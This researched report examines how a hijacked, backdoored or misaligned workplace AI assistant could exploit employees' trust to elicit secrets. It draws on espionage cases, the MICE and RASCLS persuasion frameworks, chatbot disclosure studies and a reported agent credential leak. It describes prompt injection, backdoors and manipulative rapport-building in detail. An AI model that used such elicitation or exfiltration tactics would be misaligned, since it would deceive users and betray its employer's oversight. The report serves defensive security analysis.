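# How a compromised or misaligned AI assistant could exploit personal trust to obtain secrets

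## What does it mean for an AI assistant to exploit trust to obtain secrets?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People ask AI assistants for recipes, legal explanations and advice about a bad week. Many also use one at work. A workplace assistant is an AI system that an employer provides or permits. Besides conversing, it can often read files, send messages or use other software tools.

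An assistant's tools make a large difference to what it can do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a holiday. A chatbot can only write out a travel plan, while an agent, meaning a model that acts as well as answers, checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. Many workplace assistants both chat and act, so an employee may be chatting with the same system that has access to confidential files.

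Employers with a lot to protect have adopted these systems quickly. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has over 1.3 million users, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers inside its analytic platforms within a couple of years (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*).

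### Trust, rapport and elicitation

Trust in an assistant can mean confidence that its answers are correct. It can also mean relational trust, where the user feels a relationship with the assistant and treats it as a confidant, or at least as a well-disposed colleague. A user can easily have one kind of trust without the other. For example, an accountant may recheck every sum an assistant produces and still tell it about a failing marriage. Rapport is the sense of ease and mutual understanding that makes a person willing to talk. Whether the assistant actually understands the person hardly matters here, because feeling understood is what makes the person talk more freely.

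Users can develop relational trust in AI products that were not designed as companions. FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, sharply distinguishes companion products such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed to sustain emotional relationships, from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and complete tasks. That distinction reflects what the designers intended, and users do not always treat a product as its designers intended. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA, described a device he had put in his ten-year-old son's room to play Bon Jovi. The manufacturer added AI to it through an update, without telling customers, and the boy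 was soon describing it as the most sympathetic friend he had. One child's experience is weak evidence about engineers at a defence contractor, but he became attached to a device that nobody in his family had bought as a companion.

In offices, habit may matter more than a feeling of friendship with the assistant, though the two can develop together. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* describes people who return to the same system every day to ask questions and upload files, until the exchange feels ordinary and they become less careful about security.

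In intelligence work, elicitation means drawing out information through conversation without revealing that this is the purpose. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US agency that oversees security at defence contractors, adds that the elicitor has decided beforehand what to collect and that the target does not know they are being targeted. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines the term in much the same way but emphasises avoiding suspicion.

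The DCSA leaflet lists human tendencies that make people vulnerable to elicitation, and most of them are ordinary good manners or vanity. People like to be helpful, to seem competent and to feel appreciated. They also underestimate the value of their information, which is very harmful because an elicitor can collect small, unclassified facts over a long period and combine them to learn something that no single answer would have revealed.

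Recruitment goes further than elicitation because it means getting a person to pass on secrets or access knowingly and repeatedly. In SpyCast, Usher says that a case officer, an intelligence officer who handles human sources, traditionally finds people who have the information, gets to know them, learns what motivates them, and perhaps steers them towards working in secret for another government. Recruitment is much harder for a machine than elicitation because a recruit knows what he is doing, while a target of elicitation may never find out that he was drawn out.

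Both are forms of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access harms an organisation, knowingly or not. CISA's *Defining Insiders Threats*, from the US agency responsible for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and divides the unintentional kind into negligence (ignoring the rules) and accident (mistyping an address, clicking on a bad link). An employee who has told too much to a friendly assistant fits neither category well, because she did not knowingly ignore a rule or share the information by mistake. Insiders recruited by outside criminals are classed separately, as "collusive" threats.

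Whether the assistant itself counts as an insider is less settled. CISA defines an insider as "any person" with access or knowledge, and Pistillo and colleagues note that most official definitions are also limited to people. They argue that agencies should treat the AI model itself as a source of insider risk, because it has authorised access that it can misuse. Graves argues more cautiously that a model with tasks, access and discretion occupies an "insider-like position", even though it does not betray anyone for money or ideology. On this view, two insiders are involved when an assistant exploits an employee's trust, and the employee may not know that anything has happened.

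### How a secret can leave through an assistant

Secrets can escape through a workplace assistant in three ways:

- The assistant passes on data that it can already read.
- The user volunteers the secret, unasked.
- The assistant uses the relationship to obtain something that the user would otherwise have withheld.

An engineer might know that her company's new turbine has a problem with cracked blades, which the company has not yet disclosed. If the assistant can open the folder containing the test report, it can send the report out without talking to her. If she pastes the report into the chat to get help with a summary, she has volunteered it, and whoever stores or later steals the conversation has it too. The assistant exploits her trust only in a third case, where it cannot reach the report and she knows better than to mention it, but after months of pleasant and useful conversation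 the assistant leads her to mention it anyway.

The boundary is harder to identify in a transcript than to define, because it depends on what the user "would otherwise have withheld." A record of the engineer confiding in her assistant does not show what she would have told a more businesslike one. Finding that out requires comparing people who talked to different assistants. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison by randomly assigning participants to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to extract personal details.

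Affection alone does not make a disclosure exploitation either. A lonely employee may tell everything to an assistant because of their relationship, even though the assistant has no hostile purpose. Nobody has exploited the relationship in that case, and the danger lies in where the record goes afterwards.

An assistant can exploit trust to obtain information, such as the turbine report or the name of a colleague with money troubles, or access, such as a permission, an approval or a credential like a password. The two overlap, since a password is information that gives access. The difference matters because people guard them differently. An employee who would never discuss a classified project may click "allow" when a familiar assistant requests permission to read one more folder, and may not think of the click as a disclosure. The assistant can then read the data and pass it on without any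 further conversation.

An incident reported in October 2026 suggests that an AI agent can expose secrets without seducing anyone. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report by WIRED magazine, which relied on unnamed sources. According to them, a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. The contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, but these also gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran on the network for two months. While working, it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that the US standards institute NIST had flagged as high risk. Accenture replied that an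 independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit.

If WIRED's sources are right, the contractor handed over access for convenience and the agent passed it on. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent coaxed anyone. The case is a useful comparison because the exploitation of trust is a separate concern only if it adds to the risk from simpler failures like this one.

### What makes an assistant hostile

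An assistant that does what its user and employer intend has no reason to draw secrets out of anyone. If an assistant does so, something must have gone wrong with it. Who is behind the harm, if anyone, depends on what went wrong.

A hijacked assistant is a sound model following an outsider's instructions. The outsider typically delivers them by prompt injection, which means placing them in material the assistant reads, such as a document or web page, so that it obeys them as if they came from its user or its operator (the organisation that configures and runs it).

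A backdoored assistant is a model that someone has altered in training so that it behaves harmfully when a particular trigger appears. Until then, it may behave like any other assistant.

A misaligned assistant is a model whose learned aims differ from those its developer or employer intended. It can act without an outside attacker, so there may be no spy or foreign service responsible.

The term "compromised assistant" covers assistants that have been hijacked or backdoored, and those whose operator has turned hostile. In the last case, the threat comes from the operator, and the model may be working exactly as configured.

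All of these differ from the more familiar case of a human criminal or spy who uses AI to write messages. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes agents who approach technology executives while posing as investors, customers or headhunters, and who use AI to compile dossiers, generate social media profiles and invent plausible cover stories. A human still chooses the target and runs the deception, with AI as a writing aid. That human starts as a stranger and has to overcome whatever wariness the victim has of strangers. A workplace assistant starts with much more trust, because the employer has vouched for it and the employee comes to it for help several times a day.

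### Where the concern came from

People have worried about confiding in chatbots for nearly as long as the current generation of chatbots has existed. *Chatbot Honeypot* (Campbell, 2023), an opinion article published in Scientific American that July, explained this worry to general readers. Remaya Campbell, an intelligence analyst, took the title from the spy's trick of using romance as bait. The article begins with Jack Teixeira, the Massachusetts Air National Guardsman accused of leaking classified documents to a group of friends on the chat application Discord. Campbell observed that conversations between friends were beginning to include AI participants.

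Campbell argued that companion apps encourage attachment, and that attached users tell them things they tell nobody else. He cited a study in which patients seemed more willing to divulge sensitive health information to a chatbot than to a physician, and quoted a user of the companion app Replika who had told it things that "no one else on this planet knows about". People with security clearances may be especially drawn to these apps, since their employers discourage them from sharing the details of their work, and the strain of it, with anyone in their lives. The apps keep the conversations, and a foreign intelligence service could want them. Campbell saw in this a new class of insider threat, the "unwitting leaker", who turns to a chatbot for connection and lets sensitive information slip. He complained that no counterintelligence guidance existed for such users.

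The Scientific American article reported no case of this happening. Campbell conceded that there was "no indication that the most popular chatbot apps are currently exploitative", and saw the danger in imitations by little-known developers, since a malicious app could hide among them. Most of the argument concerned users who volunteer secrets and strangers who later obtain the transcripts. A chatbot asked for information only at the end, when Jed, a companion Campbell had just created, opened by asking what Campbell did for a living. Almost anyone might ask this innocently, but Campbell's point was that users who have not checked who owns the app cannot tell whether the question is innocent.

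According to Gizmodo's *AI Could Lull Humans Into a False Sense of Complacency*, a British paper described the more active version a few months later, in which chatbots could form emotional relationships with people and then use that trust to manipulate them. As support, the paper cited a report of a man who declared himself "happily retired from human relationships" after spending time with a chatbot. The report is evidence that he became attached to the chatbot, but not that the chatbot manipulated him.

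By 2026, officials and security specialists were treating the subject as a practical one. ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) reports that questions about the use of AI applications have begun to come up in clearance cases in the US intelligence community. China gave companies until July 15, 2026 to curb features that foster emotional dependency, and FDD notes that the rules name national security as a core objective. Usher suggested in SpyCast that Chinese intelligence may already be using companion systems, but he presented this as a worry and cited no instance. Evidence that anyone is exploiting trust in this way has lagged well behind the concern about it.

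The risk is real only if people disclose more within a relationship with an AI than they would without one, and an assistant could come to exploit this. A trial by Zhan and colleagues with 502 participants gives some support to the first condition. Chatbots built to extract personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones, and social strategies worked best. However, the trial measured disclosure of personal details, not an employer's secrets, and the chatbots were hostile because the researchers had made them so. If people do confide more but no assistant ever exploits this, the remaining problems are oversharing and who keeps the records. If rapport gets a hostile assistant nothing extra, an employer can concentrate on what the assistant is able to read and send rather than on its relationship with staff.

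## How do spies obtain secrets through friendship and romance?

Human spies have long used friendship and romance to get secrets, and court records describe in detail how some of them did it. These cases help show what a relationship can add, because some of the people who gave up secrets had kept them for years until someone they cared about asked. One relationship lasted only a few weeks before the first secret changed hands, and another lasted at least two years.

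### The recruitment cycle

The CIA teaches its officers to find sources in a fixed series of steps, which Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, set out in 2013 for the agency's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. (Intelligence officers call a person who agrees to spy an "agent", a word that has nothing to do here with AI agents.)

The cycle begins with spotting, which means identifying someone who could supply information that analysts or policymakers want. In assessing, the case officer finds out whether the person has access to that information and starts to learn what he wants and where he is vulnerable. Developing means building a relationship with him and seeing how he responds to small requests. The officer recruits him only after this, by openly proposing that he spy. Handling means training the new source, meeting him, telling him what to look for and taking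 his reports. Burkett adds a last step, in which the officer passes the source on to a colleague or ends the relationship.

The officer becomes an associate, then a friend, then a confidant. By the time he makes his proposal, refusing it may mean losing a friend. The officer also takes a risk, because he has to reveal what he wants to somebody who may report him. Instructors at the OSS, the American intelligence service of the Second World War, told officers to prepare a way out in case of refusal.

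### Why people agree to spy

American intelligence officers traditionally sum up the motives for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, sold secrets to the Americans in 1953 because he was supporting both a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of conviction for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. Compromise means blackmail and other coercion. CIA training discourages it because people who spy under threat are resentful and do as little as they can. Ego covers both the pleasure of feeling important and wounded pride, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

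Burkett considers this list superficial. His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell some information for $50,000, which he needed to avoid bankruptcy. He meant to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, paid him, then said the Soviets could protect him only if they knew which of their own people might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the name of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had come for money, but he gave a man who presented himself as his protector far more than he had planned to sell. This account comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and he had some reason to exaggerate his skill.

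Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. He borrowed the six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to comply. MICE describes what a recruit wants or fears, while RASCLS describes how two people interact, so it can also apply to someone with no debts, grudges or guilty secrets.

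Reciprocation is the feeling that a favour must be repaid. A case officer may create it by helping someone with a visa, or just by giving advice on a minor problem. Even a concession can produce the feeling. When the psychologist Robert Cialdini declined to buy a five-dollar circus ticket from a Boy Scout, the boy offered him chocolate bars at a dollar each, and Cialdini bought two although he does not like chocolate.

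People also tend to comply with authority. *Romeo Spies*, a popular history on the CIA's website, describes a case from Paris in the 1960s. A devout Catholic who worked as an interpreter at NATO's command centre was passing secrets to her lover, an East German spy, and felt guilty about both the affair and the spying. He arranged for a colleague disguised as a priest to hear her confession. The colleague absolved her and encouraged her to carry on.

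People find an opportunity more attractive when it is scarce and may soon disappear. So a case officer may tell a hesitant source that the officer's superiors will end the relationship unless they see proof that the source is useful.

Commitment and consistency is the wish to keep behaving as one has before. The classic first request in espionage is for an office's internal telephone directory, which is not public but hardly seems worth protecting. Someone who has handed it over finds it easier to hand over something more sensitive. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators persuaded captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then to write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some of the airmen eventually confessed falsely on film to dropping germ bombs.

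People come to like those who are similar to them and who praise them. Burkett writes that an officer should want the source to see him as one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who truly understands the source. Social proof, the tendency to do what others do, is harder to use in espionage because spies work in secret. An officer can still reassure a nervous source by talking about others who made the same choice, such as Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA.

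Burkett supports this scheme with Cialdini's experiments on everyday compliance and with stories from intelligence work. But agreeing to an everyday request, such as buying unwanted chocolate, is very different from committing treason. Herbig (2017) has the same reservation about reciprocation in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. She writes that a favour will reliably produce some helpful response, but that response may be an equally harmless favour. The principles explain how a person takes the next small step better than they explain why a few people keep taking such steps.

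### Elicitation without recruitment

A case officer can ask a recruited source for exactly what he wants. Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey, gave documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985. According to Herbig, his contact at the Israeli consulate telephoned him with the titles of classified reports. Kadish took the reports home from the arsenal's library, and the contact photographed them in his basement.

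An elicitor cannot ask for documents by title, but he never has to propose a crime, so the target never has to decide whether to commit one. The target just answers a question about his week or corrects a mistake about his field. The elicitor needs no money or secret meetings, and if a question gets no useful answer, he can change the subject. What he learns usually comes from the target's memory, so there may be no missing document or suspicious download to find afterwards.

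Elicitation can turn into recruitment without anyone saying so. The messages a retired army officer received on a dating site in 2022 show how quickly this can happen.

### David Slater and the dating site

David Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he became a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. He had a Top Secret clearance, and that month he signed a nondisclosure agreement and took training on unauthorised disclosure and counterintelligence awareness. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), contains these details and quotes nine messages he received.

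From about February 2022, Slater attended classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine and corresponded, by email and through a foreign dating site, with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. In the earliest message prosecutors quote, from March 7, the correspondent asked whether he trusted an American intelligence report about the number of Russian troops in Ukraine. Anyone following the war might have asked that, but four days later the correspondent asked what the screens showed in "the special room".

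By March 15, Slater was passing on news. The correspondent thanked him for being the first to mention that NATO members were travelling by train, which Ukrainian news had announced only that evening. The same correspondent called him "my secret informant love" and asked how his meetings had gone. On March 18, the correspondent asked whether NATO and President Biden had a secret plan "to help us". On March 23, the correspondent was delighted that Slater heard about a certain country before others did, hoped he would share such news right away, and wrote, "You are my secret agent. With love."

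Five days after that message, Slater sent information about military targets classified as Secret, and on April 13 he sent more, about Russian military capabilities. The correspondent kept thanking and encouraging him, and in one message praised his "valuable information" about two American officials who were going to Kyiv. On April 21, the correspondent recalled that Slater was working in the operations centre that day and supposed there must be a lot of interesting news there.

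The first disclosure that prosecutors charged came only three weeks after the first question they quote. Many of the messages fit Burkett's account of liking and commitment, because the sender praised Slater for what he had already told and treated telling more as the natural next step. The sender also called him a secret agent. In a love letter, that makes spying sound like a game, but Slater could hardly have missed the meaning, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The quoted messages contain nothing like a formal proposal to spy, and he seems to have moved from answering questions to knowingly passing secrets without one.

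Fortune (2025) reports that the authorities arrested Slater in March 2024. He pleaded guilty in July 2025, and in October a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $25,000 fine, according to Brading's Air Force account of the case, *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*. At the time of his plea, the authorities had not said whether his correspondent was who she claimed to be or whether a foreign intelligence service was involved. Nobody explained in court why a man with 39 years of active and reserve duty had shared secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025).

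The indictment leaves out Slater's side of the conversation. Prosecutors chose the messages to prove a crime, and without his replies readers cannot tell how much the correspondent drew out of him and how much he volunteered to impress her. He may have boasted about his work before she asked about it.

Even so, Slater's case is the nearest human parallel to a relationship with a chatbot. His correspondent was unverified, and the relationship consisted largely of frequent, affectionate written messages that showed a good memory for his working week. Recent training did not stop him. Slater evidently thought he was writing to a woman whose country was under attack, whereas an employee knows that a workplace assistant is a program and has no such reason to rescue it. But an assistant that helps with someone's work has a reason to ask about that work every day, while a woman on a dating site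 has no legitimate reason to ask what is on the screens at Strategic Command.

### Mariam Thompson

Mariam Thompson had a much longer relationship before anyone asked her for a secret. She was born in Beirut, became an American citizen and worked for more than a decade as a contract linguist with US forces. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Department Linguist Sentenced to 23 Years in Prison*, she began talking to a Lebanese man by video chat in 2017 and over time developed a romantic interest in him. She learned that he had a relative in Lebanon's interior ministry. He also claimed to have received a ring from Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, a Lebanese movement the United States designates as a terrorist organisation.

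By the end of 2019, Thompson was working at a special operations base in Iraq. On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike killed the Iranian commander Qasem Soleimani. The man then began asking her who had helped the Americans target Soleimani. He wanted the information for "them", which Thompson understood to mean Hezbollah. She opened dozens of files on human sources. By the time the FBI arrested her on February 27, she had given him the identities of at least eight clandestine informants, along with at least ten US targets and various military tactics.

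The order of events is uncertain. Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon linguist sentenced to 23 years for exposing US sources in Iraq* (2021) reports that prosecutors said she first accessed classified files on December 30, four days before Soleimani died. If that date is right, either the man's requests began earlier than the Justice Department's account suggests, or she started looking before he asked.

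Her motive is clearer. She told the court, "I just wanted to have someone to love me in my old age." In *Confessions of Lebanese-American Translator Who Spied for Hezbollah*, which the magazine Majalla compiled from FBI notes and her letter to the judge, she explains that she expected the man to leave her if she refused. She also calls Hezbollah a terrorist organisation and says that she hates it. Her account may be self-serving, since she was a defendant asking for mercy, but prosecutors also argued that she hoped the man would marry her. She is hard to place in MICE. She did not spy for money or for a cause she believed in, nobody appears to have blackmailed her, and ego does not really describe a fear of being alone.

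The published accounts do not establish whether the man courted Thompson for her access from the beginning. He may have been sincere until the airstrikes made her knowledge valuable to people he knew. She exposed informants in either case. Because other sincere relationships could change in the same way, a long period without any suspicious request does not make a later request safe.

### The secretaries of Bonn

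East Germany routinely used romance to obtain secrets. Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, the country's Ministry for State Security, believed that one woman with the right access could supply more intelligence than ten male diplomats. World War II had left West Germany short of eligible men, and many single women held government jobs in Bonn, then the capital, so Wolf sent men to court them.

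According to the CIA's history, screening eliminated 99 percent of the candidates. Most of those who passed were between 25 and 35, well educated and well mannered. Each man took on a false identity and studied a particular woman's likes and vulnerabilities before arranging to meet her as if by chance. After the affair began, he asked her to spy. He usually did this in a neutral country so that he could escape if she reacted badly. Many women ended the relationship, but others had already begun to suspect the truth and agreed.

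The Los Angeles Times article *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* describes a film in which a woman tells her own story. The West German government later showed the film to its secretaries as a warning. The woman is evidently the person the CIA's history calls by her East German codename, Inge. In 1973, just after separating from her husband, she was on holiday in Bulgaria with her daughter, who burst into tears at the table because her father was not there. The next day a man introduced himself at the beach. The girl took to him immediately, and the mother fell in love with him.

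The man was an East German spy who had recently fled the West after his earlier affair with a secretary was exposed. When a newspaper revealed who he was, he confessed to Inge, and she stayed with him. His service paid for her to learn French and stenography, which helped her get a job in the West German chancellery. For several years she stayed late at the office to photocopy and microfilm documents about the internal workings of the leadership, and her colleagues thought she was hard-working. The couple married about a year after they met. Neither account gives the date of his first request.

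The authorities arrested Inge in 1977, and the man escaped. She then found out that the East Germans had staged the wedding. A court sentenced her to four years and three months in prison. "I wanted just one thing: security and a home for my child," she says in the film.

Some of these relationships lasted much longer. In July 1977 a divorced translator at the American embassy met a man on the banks of the Rhine who said he worked for a research company devoted to world peace. They were engaged within three months. For 12 years she met him once a month and gave him thousands of secret documents, without ever asking what he did with them. A Stasi defector betrayed the couple in 1991. By the time of her trial in 1996 her lover was dead, and she used the proceedings to try to find out whether he had really loved her. The judge blamed her "blind adoration" and gave her a suspended sentence. The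 Soviets also used this method. *Secretary Who Spied for Soviets Gets Eight Yrs* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that Margret Höke, a secretary who worked for five West German presidents, admitted to spying for 15 years for a boyfriend from the KGB and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

According to the CIA's history, the Stasi sometimes sent a replacement when a man had to disappear. Women who had been spying for love typically rejected the replacement and stopped spying, while those who had come to enjoy espionage often accepted him and continued. If this is accurate, the first group kept spying out of affection for a particular man and weren't just using the relationship as an excuse, because they stopped after he left even though they still had the same jobs and access. However, the history is a light Valentine's Day feature and gives no numbers.

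Each affair took up years of a trained man's time, and most of the women he might have approached were of no use to him. West Germany prosecuted 40 women for this kind of espionage over four decades. The government also warned its employees about it for years with posters and the film, but a poster does little to relieve loneliness. Hans-Gert Lange, a spokesman for the West German domestic security service, told the Los Angeles Times that loneliness played a large part in the problem.

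Some women did not know which country they were helping. The interpreter in Paris believed her lover worked for Danish military intelligence. In Bonn in 1959, an East German spy told his girlfriend he was spying for the Soviets, according to a historian's reconstruction in the NZ Herald. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. It hides who is really asking, and can also make helping easier for the source to justify.

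### A consulting job for Taiwan

Tai Shen Kuo used a false flag with men who considered him a friend and business contact. Herbig describes him as a naturalised American from Taiwan who sold furniture in New Orleans and was good at making useful friends. While expanding his business to China, Kuo got to know a Chinese government employee, who became his handler.

In the late 1990s, Kuo met James Fondren at a country club in Louisiana. Fondren had recently retired as an Air Force lieutenant colonel and was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, whom Kuo described as an academic. Fondren earned between $800 and $1,500 per paper, and Kuo remained his only client. Soon afterwards the three men played golf together in China. Fondren had no access to secrets at the time, but in 2001 he took a job with the US Pacific Command's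 office in Washington and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing for Kuo, and some of the papers now contained classified information.

Kuo moved faster with Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst whom he met at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retirement and hoped for a well-paid consulting career. Kuo told him he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where Kuo paid for his gambling. He soon asked to see public reports, then more restricted material, and eventually classified documents. Bergersen believed everything was going to Taiwan, a friendly government, but Kuo was sending it to China. The material included secret details of planned American arms sales to Taiwan.

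The FBI recorded the two men in a rental car, where Kuo tucked a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said on the recording that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Agents arrested both men in February 2008. They arrested Kuo at Fondren's house, which led investigators to Fondren as well. Bergersen received four years and nine months in prison, and Fondren received three years.

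Herbig lists money as Bergersen's first motive, but she adds his wish to please a generous friend and, perhaps equally important, the career Kuo had promised him. The friendship also made the payments look like consulting fees for Fondren and a future partner's hospitality for Bergersen, rather than bribes.

### How common friendship is as a route into espionage

Dramatic cases can give a false impression of how people usually come to spy. Herbig compiled published information on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, most (39) volunteered, 27 were recruited, and one case is unclear from the published sources. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, friends recruited eight, and family members three.

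Herbig also coded each person's motives. Someone could have more than one, so the middle column below adds up to more than 67.

| Motive, among the 67 who began since 1990 | People who had it at all | People for whom it was the only or main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 37 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 30 | 24 |
| Ingratiation | 22 | 7 |
| Disgruntlement | 20 | 10 |
| Recognition | 18 | 1 |
| Thrills | 5 | 0 |
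| Coercion | 2 | 0 |

Herbig counted 134 motives among 67 people. Money made up 28 percent of the motives and played some part for 37 of the people, more than half. Another 22 percent of the motives were divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States.

Ingratiation, the wish to get into someone's good graces, is the motive closest to friendship and romance. It played some part for a third of the group but was the main motive for only about a tenth. Its share of all motives rose from 6 percent among people who began spying before 1980 to 16 percent among those who began since 1990. But the number of people for whom it was the only or main motive hardly changed, from five in the earliest period to seven in each later one. The wish to please someone seems to be more common as an additional motive than as a sufficient one.

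Even among the 22 people, many had not been deliberately charmed by a spy. Rosario Ames was helping her husband, Aldrich, and Nathaniel Nicholson was helping his father, who was in prison. Donald Keyser's case is closer to those above. He thought he was helping his lover with her graduate research, but she was an intelligence officer. Herbig noticed that people in all these situations described what they had done as helping. She suggests that people are more comfortable giving away a secret when they see it as a kindness to a friend rather than a betrayal.

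A relationship can also matter after someone has decided to spy for other reasons. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, passed secrets to Moscow off and on for 15 years and became emotionally dependent on handlers with whom he exchanged letters at hidden drop sites. "I hate silence," he wrote in March 2000, when they had not replied, and he described his service to them as "a long and lonely time". His letters are further evidence that a person can form this kind of attachment largely in writing, but not that the attachment made him a spy.

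Herbig reports that 68 percent of the recent group received no money, but this counts only the 50 people whose payments are known, 34 of whom were unpaid. Being unpaid also does not necessarily mean that they spied for love or principle. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid received nothing because the authorities stopped them before they could pass anything on. Another quarter acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not want money.

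### The spies who are missing from the record

These figures cover only spies whom the authorities identified, and some kinds of spy are easier to identify than others. Thirteen of the people who began spying since 1990 made their first approach through a foreign embassy, although the FBI is widely known to watch embassy entrances. Confiding in a trusted friend is less conspicuous. Herbig's group may therefore overrepresent volunteers and underrepresent people drawn in through a relationship, though nobody knows by how much.

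Court records also contain hardly any trace of the many West German women who ended an affair when the man asked them to spy. Without knowing how many targets refused, researchers cannot calculate how often romance worked, and looking only at successful cases makes it seem more effective than it was.

The motives are uncertain too. Herbig's coders worked from published sources and interviewed no one, and she acknowledges that ranking a person's motives was subjective. Convicted spies also have reasons to prefer some explanations, since a judge may sympathize more with a spy who claims to have acted out of love than with one who claims to have needed money.

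Recent European research covers different countries but has the same limitation. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analysed convictions in European NATO and EU countries between 2010 and 2021, partly because earlier work was mostly single case studies from the English-speaking world. In 2026 the Swedish Defence Research Agency published a study of 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the cases came from 20 countries and that nearly all the spies were men, unlike the secretaries of Bonn. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases and that more than half of the spies received money.

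The Swedish researchers sorted motives by MICE, which has no separate category for affection or the wish to please. Cases like Thompson's would have to go under another heading, so it is hard to tell from the study whether they have become more or less common. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who commented on the study for Science Norway, said that Russia's recruiters are skilled at making people feel valued and do not always reveal whom they work for. He called the known cases "the tip of the iceberg", partly because encrypted apps have made the communications hard to trace.

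Targets of elicitation are probably the least visible of all, because a person who let slip a few useful facts to a friendly stranger may not have broken any law.

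## Do people tell a chatbot more when it builds rapport?

Experiments can measure how much more people disclose when someone is friendly, which court records rarely show. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people who talked to a sympathetic chatbot disclosed more than those who talked to an ordinary one, which asked them almost nothing. They disclosed less than people whose chatbot kept asking for personal details but showed little sympathy, though they seem to have lied far less often.

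### What people disclose when nobody is attacking

People confide in chatbots without any coaxing. According to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), OpenAI estimates that more than a million of its users have conversations each week that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. Many users also believe that laws such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, protect what they type, but those laws don't cover most chatbot companies. Zhan and colleagues cite an analysis of published ChatGPT conversations in which people revealed private medical records and payslips.

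Users often report that a chatbot's apparent empathy makes them share more. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American adults who had all found a chatbot empathetic at some point. Almost all said they disclosed more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One woman had talked at length about her father's death to a chatbot that referred back to things she had told it before.

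Almost all of them also thought the empathy was a programmed imitation, and most thought a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them. They still valued the empathy because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation and often gave useful advice. One man said he could tell a program more than a person because it had no genuine empathy, so he would not feel embarrassed. Reminding employees that an assistant is only a machine may do little good, since most of these people already knew that.

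Sympathy could also put people off. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to his irritation instead of fixing the problem he had raised. Most participants wanted little empathy when they were working, looking up facts or solving a problem, so an assistant that tried to charm office workers might annoy many of them. But participants did not always keep work and feelings apart. One told ChatGPT about a hard day with a difficult client, and it encouraged him.

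Most of the 21 participants took no steps to protect their privacy. A few typed instead of speaking because they found it too easy to say more than they intended aloud. A few others assumed that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their data, which is dangerous if the operator is hostile. However, Cao and colleagues relied on participants' own explanations of their behaviour, and people can be wrong about what made them talk.

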